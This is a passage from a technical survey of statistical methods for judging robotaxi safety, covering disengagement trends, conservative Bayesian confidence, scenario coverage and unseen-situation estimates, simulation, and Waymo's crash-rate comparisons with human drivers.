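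Records of disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the system during a test, are a tempting source of evidence because disengagements are much more common than crashes. They also tend to become less frequent as developers improve the software. Zhao and colleagues fitted several statistical models of this improvement to 51 months of reports from Waymo, an American robotaxi company, covering 528 disengagements. At the end of that period, the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

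They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but not for judging safety. A safety driver who trusts the vehicle more may pay less attention and take over less often, so the number of takeovers can fall while the danger stays the same. The trend also comes from earlier versions of the software, so if a new update makes the vehicle much worse, the forecast will not change until the next failure.

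With the beliefs in the example, CBI cannot support a claim better than the engineering goal, however much clean driving there is, because the assessor has given no reason to think that the vehicle might beat that goal. CBI can also require far more driving after a death. After one death, the formula of Zhao and colleagues requires about 1.6 billion miles in total to restore 95% confidence in human-level safety, compared with about 435 million for the classical method. This is because the assessor's 90% confidence covers every rate from the goal down to the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. In the worst case, all of that 90% is at the floor, where a death would be almost impossible, so a death is strong evidence that the vehicle falls short of the goal. A company that wants credit for such a strong belief has to accept the extra miles if a death occurs.

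The worst prior also depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues show that the prior that gives the lowest confidence in a limit on the death rate is different from the one that gives the highest expected death rate. If the company uses the worst prior for one question to answer the other, its result will be too optimistic.

### Bootstrapping

A city deciding whether to let the pilot service continue for another three months needs to know how likely those months are to pass without a serious crash, which is a narrower question than what the vehicle's lifetime death rate will be. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini developed a way to answer it in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021), and Bishop and colleagues published a fuller version in 2022. Under their method, a company first claims safety only for a limited stretch of driving ahead. If that stretch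 passes without a mishap, the longer record supports a claim about a longer stretch, and so on.

Their simplest model needs one belief: the probability, P, that the self-driving functions have no dangerous fault at all and will never cause a mishap. The assessor states nothing about how often a faulty system would fail. In the worst case, all the remaining probability sits on a single failure rate, q. After a clean stretch of length T, the chance that a further stretch of length F will also be clean is

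[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T+F)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T]

where q takes whatever value makes the result smallest. A very high q would probably have shown itself already, and a very low one is unlikely to cause trouble soon, so the worst value lies between them.

For rare mishaps, the answer depends only on P and on the ratio of F to T. Bishop and colleagues call the longest stretch that meets the required confidence the "confidence horizon", and write it as k times the clean driving so far. These are some of their figures for 95% confidence:

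| Length of the next stretch, as a multiple of past clean driving (k) | Prior belief needed that the system has no dangerous fault (P) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.95 |

An assessor has to start with a belief of about 95% to claim 95% confidence in a stretch 100 times as long as the record, so the record adds almost nothing. The record adds much more when the extension is modest. An assessor who starts at 50% can reach 95% for a stretch one-fifth as long as the record.

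In one of Bishop and colleagues' numerical cases, a developer tests vehicles that each drive 10,000 km a month. Its evidence supports 80% confidence that the accident rate is no more than one in 100 million km, which is low enough that they treat it as zero for this short test. The developer requires a 90% chance of no mishap, which gives a k of 3. It starts with one vehicle. After a month without a mishap it can run three vehicles for a month, and after another it runs nine. By the end of the third month the fleet has completed 13 vehicle-months, so the horizon is three times that, or 39 vehicle-months. Nine vehicles will take about 4.3 months to drive that much, and by then the horizon will have moved further out.

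The developer has learned something useful, but it has not shown that its vehicles are as safe as human drivers. Thirty-nine vehicle-months is 390,000 km. At one accident per 100 million km, which Bishop and colleagues describe as near the human average, the chance of an accident over that distance is about 0.4%. For the developer's vehicles, the method guarantees only that this chance is no more than 10%. A city might reasonably accept that guarantee for a small pilot, since a small pilot limits the number of people exposed while the evidence is weak.

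A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. If a company adds vehicles at a steady rate, total driving grows with the square of time, and the horizon in calendar time is

(√(k + 1) − 1) × time since the fleet began to grow

With a k of 5, a fleet of constant size that has driven for a year without a mishap has a horizon of five years, but one that has grown steadily over that year has a horizon of about 17 months. If the company with the growing fleet doubles its production after five years, its horizon drops at once from 7.2 years to 5.8, even though it has still had no mishaps. A regulator could use the formula in reverse to decide how quickly a company may add vehicles without making the horizon too short.

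Bishop and colleagues think the method suits machines that do simple jobs in controlled places, such as lorries in a mine, throughout their working lives. For cars on public roads, they recommend it only for the early period. A control system that relies on machine learning is unlikely to be free of dangerous faults, so the company has to start from a belief that the failure rate is very low rather than zero, and the two are close enough to treat as the same only over short distances. Under the simple model, a single mishap also reduces confidence to zero, because it proves that the system was not free of faults. A large fleet will eventually have a mishap even if it is acceptably safe.

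Most importantly, the next stretch of driving has to resemble the last one. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter driving. If the robotaxi company drives without a mishap from May to September, the formula with a k of 5 gives a horizon well past November, when wet leaves and early dusk arrive. The formula doesn't account for that change in conditions.

### Moving evidence to another domain

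When conditions change, the company can try to argue that the new ones are no worse. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues calculated how much confidence such an argument can add. In their example, a vehicle has driven 69 million clean miles in City A, enough for 95% confidence in human-level safety there, given the 90% prior belief. The company wants to make the same claim about City B.

| Confidence that City B is no worse than City A | Clean miles still needed in City B |
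|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

One percentage point of doubt adds 19 million miles to the driving required. At 80% confidence, the company needs more miles in City B than it needed in City A, where it had no past driving to rely on. This is because the assessor had a strong belief about the vehicle's death rate itself in City A, but for City B has stated only a weaker belief about how the two cities compare.

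Extra driving in City A cannot remove this doubt. With 80% confidence that City B is no worse than City A, and no driving in City B, the formula gives at most 78% confidence in the claim about City B. More clean miles in City A eventually reduce that confidence, because they make it more likely that City A is exceptionally safe for this vehicle, and City B is most likely to be worse in that case. Zhao and colleagues apply the same mathematics to software updates, with the old and new versions in place of the two cities.

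Safe miles in City A therefore support a conclusion about City B only through the belief that City B is no worse. In the hypothetical steel cable example, that belief is false. The robotaxi company's engineers had not thought of cables, so they might well have been 99% sure that the second city was no worse, but the vehicles killed an average of 5 people per 100 million miles there. At that rate, there is a 39% chance that nobody dies over the 19 million miles that the table requires. The company would then claim 95% confidence in human-level safety for a vehicle more than four times as deadly as a human driver. If it had been certain that the second city was no worse, it would have made the claim without driving there.

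In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (August 2026) applied a similar method to two target operational domains in the same city, one for autumn and winter and the other for spring and summer. They count scenarios instead of miles. In their example, adverse scenarios, such as heavy traffic in poor light, make up 14% of the winter domain and 9% of the summer one, so they set their confidence that summer is no worse than winter at 90%. They also assume 80% confidence, for each season, that the vehicle fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000. They want to support the claim that it fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000.

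With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter ones, the lowest possible confidence in the claim is 0.844. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899, where it levels off. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that the 1,000 winter scenarios add as much confidence as about 120 summer ones, so each counts for roughly an eighth of a summer scenario. They attribute the ceiling to the beliefs stated at the start and the limits chosen, not to the amount of winter driving alone. The short paper omits the proof and gives one illustrative example, so this ratio should not be taken as a general rule.

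The example also moves from the harder season to the gentler one. A company that had tested all summer and wanted to drive in winter could not honestly hold the "no worse" belief. Even for a move from winter to summer, the comparison of 14% with 9% can include only conditions that someone has classified as adverse. For example, steel cables expand and sag further in hot weather, but if nobody has thought of cables, the count will show that summer is safer however far they sag. Measuring how often known conditions occur in both domains gives a company good evidence for the belief, but an unknown unknown in the new domain can make the belief false without changing the measurements.

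### Missing detail in the log

All these calculations need a count of failures, but a count can omit important differences between them. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can raise a false alarm, for example by braking for a plastic bag, or miss a hazard, for example by letting the vehicle continue towards a pedestrian. A coarse log records that the monitor made a mistake but not which kind.

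The beliefs come from Zhao and colleagues, with the monitor's decisions in place of miles. As long as the monitor makes no mistakes, the assessor needs the same number of correct decisions with either log, even though one lacks detail. After one mistake, the numbers can differ greatly. In one case, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who ignores the difference between the two kinds of mistake needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. One who distinguishes them, and has evidence that neither kind occurs below some tiny minimum rate, needs about 10 trillion more. Without evidence for those minimums, no number of correct decisions is enough.

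That last, seemingly extreme result follows because CBI assumes the worst case among everything the assessor has not ruled out. The assessor believed that mistakes of both kinds together were very rare, which is compatible with a good monitor that makes only false alarms and never misses a hazard. In the worst case, the assessor had put all the favourable probability on that monitor, and a missed hazard then rules it out. The coarse log does not show this contradiction, so an assessor who uses it may think the analysis is cautious when it is optimistic.

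For companies that have only the coarse log, Salako and Muhammad suggest calculating the confidence for every possible split of the mistakes between the two kinds and reporting the lowest. Recording the kind of each mistake is better, but not always easy. If the robotaxi brakes and nothing happens, an engineer has to simulate what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on the simulation. Salako and Muhammad assume that these simulations are right. They also use illustrative targets and do not convert the monitor's mistakes into crashes per mile, so their results show that missing detail can matter, but not how much it has mattered in any real fleet.

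### When more clean driving lowers confidence

The calculations so far also treat each mile or decision as independent of the last, although a single flood can affect many trips. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, looked for the worst case when the assessor has some doubt about independence. They found that a clean record can eventually reduce confidence that the system is safe enough, unless the assessor was sufficiently confident before testing began.

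A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the robotaxi company considers three possibilities:

- **Good.** The vehicle fails on one trip in 10,000, at random. The company gives this a probability of 90%.
- **Bad at random.** It fails on one trip in 100, at random. This has a probability of 9%.
- **Bad in clusters.** It also fails on one trip in 100 overall, but all the failures fall in a very long spell of unusual weather. There is a 99% chance that the whole test takes place outside such a spell. This has a probability of 1%.

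| Clean trips | Probability that the vehicle is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 300 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 97% |
| 50,000 | 38% |
| 100,000 | Less than 1% |

The first few hundred trips without a failure rule out a vehicle that fails often and at random, so confidence rises. Confidence then falls as the clean record grows, because a good vehicle should have failed about ten times in 100,000 trips. A record that long with no failures is more likely to come from a vehicle that fails in clusters and has not yet met the weather that causes them.

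After 100,000 clean trips, most people would conclude that the vehicle is very good rather than bad, but the example does not allow for a failure rate below one in 10,000 trips. An assessor with grounds for giving some probability to a much lower rate can prevent the collapse. The practical lesson is narrower than the table suggests. A long clean record cannot distinguish an excellent vehicle from one that has not yet driven in the bad weather it handles poorly, so the company needs other evidence.

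Salako and Zhao also found situations in which a record with some failures gives more confidence than one with none. In the robotaxi example, a good vehicle would produce ten failures scattered over 100,000 trips, but a vehicle whose failures all occur together would be very unlikely to do so. In some of their other results, assuming independence does no harm. Salako and Muhammad found the same rise and fall in confidence for the safety monitor, and confidence was lower when doubt about independence was stronger. For moderate amounts of testing, the difference was small when the assessor had little doubt about independence and strong prior confidence in the system.

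### Inevitable doubt

Even a careful safety case might be wrong, because an engineer may have missed a hazard or an assumption may have failed. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) argue in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* that assessors should include this possibility in the risk they report. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which regulators had approved before its fatal crashes, as an example of how badly an approved safety claim can be wrong.

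Suppose the safety case claims a failure rate of no more than q_L, and the assessor has confidence p_L that the claim is true. If it is false, the rate could be as high as q_H. The chance of an accident on the next trip is then at most

p_L × q_L + (1 − p_L) × q_H

In one example, the claimed rate is one in a billion, the assessor is 99% confident in the claim, and the rate could be one in 1,000 if the claim is false. Combining these gives a rate of about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate, almost entirely because of the 1% chance that the claim is false.

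The same formula applies when the doubt about the robotaxi is larger. Suppose that 90% of approved designs are 100 times as safe as a human driver, as their safety cases claim, and the other 10% are ten times as deadly as a human driver. The average across all designs is then 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as for human drivers, and the bad 10% account for 99% of the deaths. Making the good designs 1,000 times as safe as human drivers would lower the average by less than 1%, while halving the share of bad designs through better checking would lower it by almost half.

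Safe operation gradually reduces the doubt. In another example, Bishop and colleagues start with 80% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 uses. Because of the remaining 20% doubt, the assessor needs 1,000 uses without an accident to put the risk on the next use at no more than one in 10,000. That bound is still ten times the claimed rate, and it falls toward that rate only slowly as accident-free uses accumulate.

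For this reason, monitoring vehicles in service and starting with small fleets make sense, and Bishop and colleagues note that industries with critical systems already take such precautions. However, these industries mostly lack an estimate of the doubt itself. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often approved safety claims have turned out to be wrong, and by how much. A robotaxi company could then base its figure of 1%, 10% or 20% on the history of similar claims, although few automated vehicles yet have a service record long enough to contribute to that history.

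## Estimating from tests and recorded driving what has not yet been seen

A statistician can put a number on the doubt about a safety claim using either a history of wrong safety claims or the company's own driving log. The robotaxis record every situation they meet, so the log shows which kinds occur daily and which have occurred only once. The statistician can use these frequencies to estimate how much of the domain the vehicles have not yet met.

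### The share of situations still unseen

The method is the Good-Turing estimate, named after Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on it as codebreakers in the Second World War. Take a log of n situations, pick one at random and hide it. The rest of the log lacks its type only if that type occurs exactly once in the whole log. If N₁ types occur once, the chance of picking one of them is N₁/n. The next situation on the road is in much the same position as the hidden one, so

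chance that the next situation is of a new type ≈ N₁/n

If the robotaxi company has recorded 10,000 situations and 50 types occur exactly once, the estimate is 50/10,000, or 0.5%, meaning that about one new situation in 200 will be of a type missing from the log. The company does not need to know how many types exist to calculate this. If another 25 types occur exactly twice, the usual 95% margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points either way.

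The estimate assumes that the recordings are independent. If 30 robotaxis pass the same inflatable dragon at a street festival in one afternoon, the log contains 30 recordings of it, and the dragon does not count as a type seen once, even though all 30 recordings come from one festival. Clusters like this make N₁, and therefore the estimated unseen share, too small.

The 0.5% also doesn't measure how dangerous the missing types are. At two situations a mile, 100 million miles contain 200 million situations, and 0.5% of those, or a million, are of types missing from the log. If one in a million of these kills somebody, they add one death per 100 million miles, which is about the rate for human drivers. If one in 10,000 does, they add 100 deaths. The company cannot tell from the log which figure is closer, because the log contains no examples of the missing types.

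A harder problem is that the estimate of 0.5% depends on how the company chooses to divide its 10,000 recordings into types. If it sorts them under six broad headings, no heading will contain exactly one recording, and the estimate will be zero. If it treats every recording as a separate type, since no two are identical, the estimate will be 100%.

De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, define a scenario as a description of everything relevant to the vehicle between a first and a last relevant event. They concede that relevance is subjective and typically judged by whoever composes the scenario. An analyst who considers cargo irrelevant will file the lorry carrying old traffic lights under "following a lorry", together with thousands of others, so N₁ does not change even though the vehicle has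 met something new.

### When a list of scenarios is long enough

Test engineers need to know when they can stop collecting data. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat this as a coupon collector's problem. The classic problem is to find how many football stickers a child must buy to complete an album when every sticker is equally common. Here, the stickers are recorded situations, and the album is the list of scenario types, such as a cut-in or an emergency stop. Some scenario types are rarer than others, so traffic calls for the general version of the problem, which allows stickers to differ in how common they are.

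Nobody knows how many types of driving situation exist, so Hauer and colleagues add one hypothetical type, assign it a probability, and reduce the probabilities of the known types so that the total is still one. A computer then draws situations at random until every type has appeared, and repeats this many times. The results show how many recordings a company needs to have, for example, a 99% chance of seeing every type. If it has more recordings than that and the hypothetical type has not appeared, it can stop collecting.

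They ran the calculation on four sets of frequencies, three of them fictional. One of the fictional sets describes motorway driving with 45 known types.

| Probability of the unseen type | Recordings needed for 99% certainty | 4.6 divided by the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,594 | 4,605 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,561 | 46,052 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 512,982 | 460,517 |

The last column uses a much simpler calculation that nearly reproduces the simulated results. When the unseen type is far rarer than the others, the child gets all the other stickers while waiting for that one, so the number of known types hardly matters. The calculation is therefore the zero-failure bound, with 4.6 in place of 3 because the certainty is 99% instead of 95%. The simulated figure in the bottom row is 11% above the formula, but the two city sets come within 1% of it at that probability, so the excess is probably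 an artefact.

The fictional motorway log has 50,000 recordings, so any particular type as common as 1 in 10,000 would have had at least a 99% chance of appearing. Hauer and colleagues go further and conclude that, with 99% probability, no unseen type that common exists. To apply the same test to a hazard as rare as the sagging steel cable, the robotaxi company would need about 460 million miles of recordings.

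The test also applies to only one missing type at a time. If the roads also contained 5,000 rare types, each with a probability of one in a million, a log of 50,000 recordings would include about 244 of them. The company would add these to its list, but the other 4,756 would remain unseen. Each is far rarer than 1 in 10,000, so the list would pass the test, yet together they would make up about 0.48% of all driving. The Good-Turing estimate would reflect this share, because about 238 of the rare types would appear exactly once, and 238/50,000 is also about 0.48%. A company that wants to know its total exposure to new situations therefore needs the Good-Turing estimate as well.

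Hauer and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Nobody knows in advance what probability to give the hypothetical type. The recordings must be independent and come from the whole area of use, since more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. The answer also depends on how the engineers, or a clustering program, sort recordings into types.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, use a neural network to sort recordings into categories and then apply the coupon collector's test to those categories. They object that labels written by experts cannot reveal scenarios outside those labels. Their network does not depend on such labels, but it can also miss new scenarios. Its inputs are the positions and speeds of vehicles and a label for the target vehicle's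 next movement, so foam on the road would show up in the data only if it changed how the traffic moved. The engineers also fix the number of categories beforehand, and the network assigns every recording to the nearest one. A situation unlike any before it therefore still ends up in an existing category, unless someone also checks how poorly it fits.

### Coverage of a scenario database

Coverage metrics measure how much of a predefined list appears in the data. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, ask whether the collected scenarios cover the relevant aspects of the domain. They separately ask whether the scenarios cover what is in the recordings, since a program that extracts scenarios can overlook part of a drive.

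For the first question they attach tags to scenarios, such as "truck" or "vehicle changing lane to the left". They then count how many scenarios in each category carry each tag:

coverage(n) = average over all pairs of category and tag of min(n, count)/n

Coverage reaches 100% when every pair has at least n examples. The cap prevents extra examples of one pair from making up for a shortage in another.

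They tried the measures on highD, a set of drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. They treated each of 109,986 vehicles in turn as the one under study, extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, and applied 18 tags. Each of the 180 pairs of category and tag had at least ten examples, so coverage was 100% for n = 10. The rarest pair, a lane change with another vehicle behind and a vehicle moving right, had 12 examples.

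By the second measure, only about 75% of the moments in the recordings fell within at least one scenario. In the rest, nothing nearby matched any of the ten descriptions, or there was no other vehicle. De Gelder and colleagues note that adding one more category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise the figure to 100%. That would be a sensible addition, but it shows how easily a definition can close a gap without new data or a closer look at those moments. They also point out that two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would score 100%.

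A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. If the robotaxi company finds only three recordings of trams in the rain, it knows where to send its test vehicles, whereas 100% coverage means only that it has recorded everything on its own list. None of the ten motorway categories has exactly one entry, so the Good-Turing estimate for this database would be zero, though hardly anyone would conclude that nothing new can happen on German motorways. De Gelder and colleagues leave it to future research to measure how complete the recordings are and how far a vehicle's design domain covers the conditions it will meet in service.

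### Common surprises and rare ones

Koopman, who co-wrote the 2019 list of factors for validation, has argued that the total rate of surprises matters less than how that rate is spread across different kinds of surprise. A few common kinds can produce the same total rate as many rare kinds. If a company fixes each kind after encountering it, the common ones soon disappear, but most of the rare ones remain. Engineers call the distribution heavy-tailed when the rare kinds together make up a large part of the total.

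Suppose a new robotaxi meets a surprise once per 1,000 miles in each of two cities. The first city has 10 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 10,000 miles. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 million miles. After the first encounter with each kind, the company fixes the car so that it handles that kind perfectly.

| Miles driven so far | City with 10 common kinds: unfixed surprises per million miles | City with 100,000 rare kinds: unfixed surprises per million miles |
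|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 999 |
| 1 million | Almost none | 990 |
| 10 million | Almost none | 905 |
| 100 million | Almost none | 368 |

After a million miles in the second city, the engineers have fixed about 995 different problems. This took them much more work than their colleagues did in the first city, and it made their vehicle 1% better.

The second city is a worst case because it assumes that each kind of surprise needs its own fix. One general rule, such as stopping for any solid object in the lane, handles many kinds, so 100,000 kinds may need only a few hundred fixes. Koopman's argument is therefore a strong reason to prefer general measures over patching each incident separately. The argument is weaker the better such measures work on surprises the engineers have not seen, but that is hard to test.

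The company can find out early which city it is in by checking how often surprises repeat. After 100,000 miles in either city, it will have met about 100 surprises. In the first city it will have met each kind about ten times, while in the second nearly all 100 will be different. The same method works on real streets, where some surprises are common and others are rare, as long as the log describes them in enough detail. If the log records each one only as "unexpected object", the different surprises in the second city will look like repeats.

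In published counts of real traffic, some types of scenario are far more common than others. In the motorway data, de Gelder and colleagues found 102,308 scenarios in which a vehicle followed another at a steady speed, but only 819 in which one merged into an occupied lane. Hauer and colleagues based only one of their sets of frequencies on real driving. It uses American city data and has six scenario types, one of them very common and the rarest making up 0.19% of scenarios.

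Neither set shows the shape of the tail, because analysts defined the categories before they counted. If German motorways were like the second city, the roughly 25,000 miles of driving in the highD recordings would contain about 25 surprises, nearly all of different kinds. The program would have put each under one of its ten headings or left it out. To measure the tail, a fleet operator would have to describe each surprise as it occurred and count how many new kinds appeared in each successive million miles. If that count stayed steady as the miles accumulated, it would suggest a heavy tail.

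### Driving conditions as a probability distribution

Test results also depend on how often each condition is tested, even when the list of conditions is complete. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. In Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats, the software's true accuracy is 90.7%. Similarly, a robotaxi company could improve its test results without changing its software by adding more drives on sunny afternoons.

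Wiesbrock's remedy is to attach probabilities to the written domain and draw tests from it at random. The modeller lists the attributes and their possible values, then states how often each value occurs. Where attributes depend on each other, as when temperatures tend to be higher in summer, the modeller describes the link with a simple function. An algorithm calculates the probability of every combination from these statements, so the modeller does not have to enter each one by hand. The computer then draws combinations in proportion to their probabilities and turns each into a concrete test, for instance by picking an exact speed from the range labelled "fast".

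Random sampling also gives a rule for when to stop testing. If the highest acceptable failure rate is p₀, the true rate is half of that, and the tester accepts a 5% risk of each kind of wrong verdict, Wiesbrock's formula requires about 32/p₀ tests. That is about 32,000 tests for a limit of one failure in 1,000, and about 32 million for a limit of one in a million.

An average error rate can hide a high error rate for one group. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a detector stays within its overall limit for missing people on a railway, but it misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin. A tester can use the model to fix one attribute, draw the others at random and test each group separately.

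Drawing tests at random from a model will produce combinations that nobody would have thought to include in a hand-written list. However, the tests will never include a condition that is missing from the model, and they will seldom include one that the model treats as rare. A condition with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each test has only a 3% chance of appearing at all in 32,000 tests.

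The worked example is a simplified railway with signals, a station, a wood and two roads crossing the track. Many of its frequencies are uniform, and it leaves out links between road users, such as drivers slowing down as they approach a crossing. Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments, tests based on even rough probability models did better than tests chosen to cover combinations evenly, but describes a thorough trial of the new technique on a concrete AI system as the next step. A model of a city's streets would have to be far larger, and its makers would need a source for the frequencies.

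A company that already has a set of tests can instead measure how closely it matches the target operational domain. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, use the total variation distance:

distance = ½ Σ |share of category in the tests − share of category on the road|

The distance runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The shares on the road are estimated from limited data, so the method starts from a range of prior beliefs and produces a range of distances. If that range is wide, the company should collect more data before it relies on the comparison.

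Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give a numerical example with 1,600 invented test scenarios and 32 categories, formed from five attributes with two values each. They deliberately included extra scenarios with bad weather, night driving and other difficult conditions, yet they report a mismatch of less than 0.5%. That figure is hard to accept as a comparison between the tests and the road. By their own settings, bad weather makes up 30% of the baseline for the road and about 38% of the tests, so the mismatch must be at least 8%. Their result would be expected if they had estimated each category's share of driving on the road almost entirely from the test scenarios, because the two sets of shares would then have to match. They acknowledge that in practice both sets often come from the same limited data, which can hide shared biases, and they plan to address this.

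Even a sound comparison would reveal little about rare hazards. If the tests leave out conditions that make up one in 100,000 situations on the road, the distance rises by only 0.00001. A small distance is therefore useful for estimating an average failure rate, but it is a poor target when searching for new dangers. A company has good reason to test dangerous conditions more often than they occur, and it can correct for this afterwards by weighting each result according to how often its conditions occur on the road.

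### What simulation adds

Simulation lets the company repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without endangering anyone. Engineers can also adapt a simulated test to the vehicle, which they cannot do with a recording. Hauer and colleagues describe a car that changes lanes into a gap between two others and comes too close to one of them. The engineers then make the software more cautious and rerun the test. The gap is now too small for the new version, so the car stays in its lane and the test no longer shows how it changes lanes. To learn that, the engineers have to widen the gap or slow the traffic until the car attempts the manoeuvre.

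Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt conclude that replaying recorded drives is generally no better than testing at random, and that each new system needs its own test cases. They recommend starting from a scenario type and using a computer to search for its most difficult versions. For the robotaxi, the program might adjust the speed of a cyclist and the length of a parked van until it found the combination that left the least room to brake. This kind of search can expose failures that no engineer predicted, but an engineer still has to choose what the scenario contains.

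Computing power still limits how many scenarios developers can simulate. Amersbach and Winner (2019), in *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, estimated that replacing distance-based testing would require about ten times as many scenarios as developers could feasibly simulate. Computers have become faster since then, but Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, cite the gap as persistent and describe adequate coverage as an open research problem. Closing the gap would let the company explore its model of the city more thoroughly, but would not add anything the model leaves out.

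For the same reason, simulated runs cannot replace recorded ones in the Good-Turing estimate. If the company simulates ten million situations and every type appears at least twice, it has probably seen nearly everything that its simulator can produce. But it cannot tell from this how much of the real city the simulator lacks.

New elements for simulated scenarios have to come from the road, accident reports or somebody's imagination, but simulation can then produce many variations of each one. The lorry carrying old traffic lights is an intermediate case, because a simulator that already contains lorries and traffic lights could produce it, but only if someone has allowed the program to load one onto the other. The brewery foam is harder to simulate, since the engineers would need to know how it looks to a camera and how much grip it leaves. After a robotaxi has skidded on it once, they can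 measure both and run thousands of simulations overnight, varying the slope of the street, the speed of the car and the depth of the foam.

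## What the crash records of robotaxi fleets show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes this mileage on its Safety Impact Hub web page, along with estimates of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
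|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| A serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The crash counts in the table follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo gives. The ranges come from the exact Poisson method, a standard way to allow for chance in small counts, and are calculated as if the human rate were known. Chance alone can't explain any of the three reductions. The reduction in the bottom row is the most impressive, but it is based on only three crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has the police report, and lists it as "unknown" until then. If two unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 91%.

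Waymo's staff wrote the peer-reviewed studies behind the hub. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2023) covered the first 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, and found no type in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers.

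The improvement varies a lot between types of crash. In the June 2026 figures, Waymo's vehicles were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have been in 404. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 88 and 169. For head-on crashes in which an airbag went off, they are 9 and 13, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

### How Waymo builds the comparison

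Police and robotaxi companies record different sets of crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires robotaxi companies to report many minor bumps that drivers would not normally report to the police. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions. Waymo therefore focuses on injuries and airbag deployments, which both sets of records include.

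NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so every 100 in police records represent about 147 actual crashes. Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to account for this. Without the correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The correction is a national estimate with no confidence interval, and reporting habits may differ between cities. Waymo does not correct the human rates for airbag-deployment or serious-injury crashes. If some of those crashes also go unreported, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

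Human and robotaxi crash rates also need to use the same unit. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts its own vehicles' crashes, so the fair comparison is with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes, which is about 1.8 times the number of crashes. An analyst who uses the number of crashes instead can make a robotaxi that crashes as often as a human driver look almost twice as dangerous.

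The last step is to match the roads. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, worked out human crash rates from police records and mileage in the areas where Waymo drives. They left out freeways. In March 2025, Waymo (2025) added an adjustment for where in each city its vehicles go. It weights the human crash rate in each district by the share of Waymo's miles there:

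human benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in the district × human crash rate in the district)

In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs. They drive 30% of their miles in the centre, so their average is 3.2. Robotaxis drive 80% of their miles there, and human drivers with the same mix of miles would average 5.2. If the robotaxis have a rate of 2.6, that is 50% below this matched benchmark but only 19% below the city average. The matched benchmark is fairer because it accounts for the robotaxis driving more in the centre, where driving is harder.

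This matching also ties the result to the domain the fleet drove. If the company in the example moves its vehicles to the suburbs, the benchmark drops from 5.2 towards 2, even though people drive no differently than before. The old comparison doesn't show how far the robotaxis' own rate will drop. Waymo's 95% reduction is therefore a finding about its de facto domain, the surface streets of five urban areas in the proportions its customers used them.

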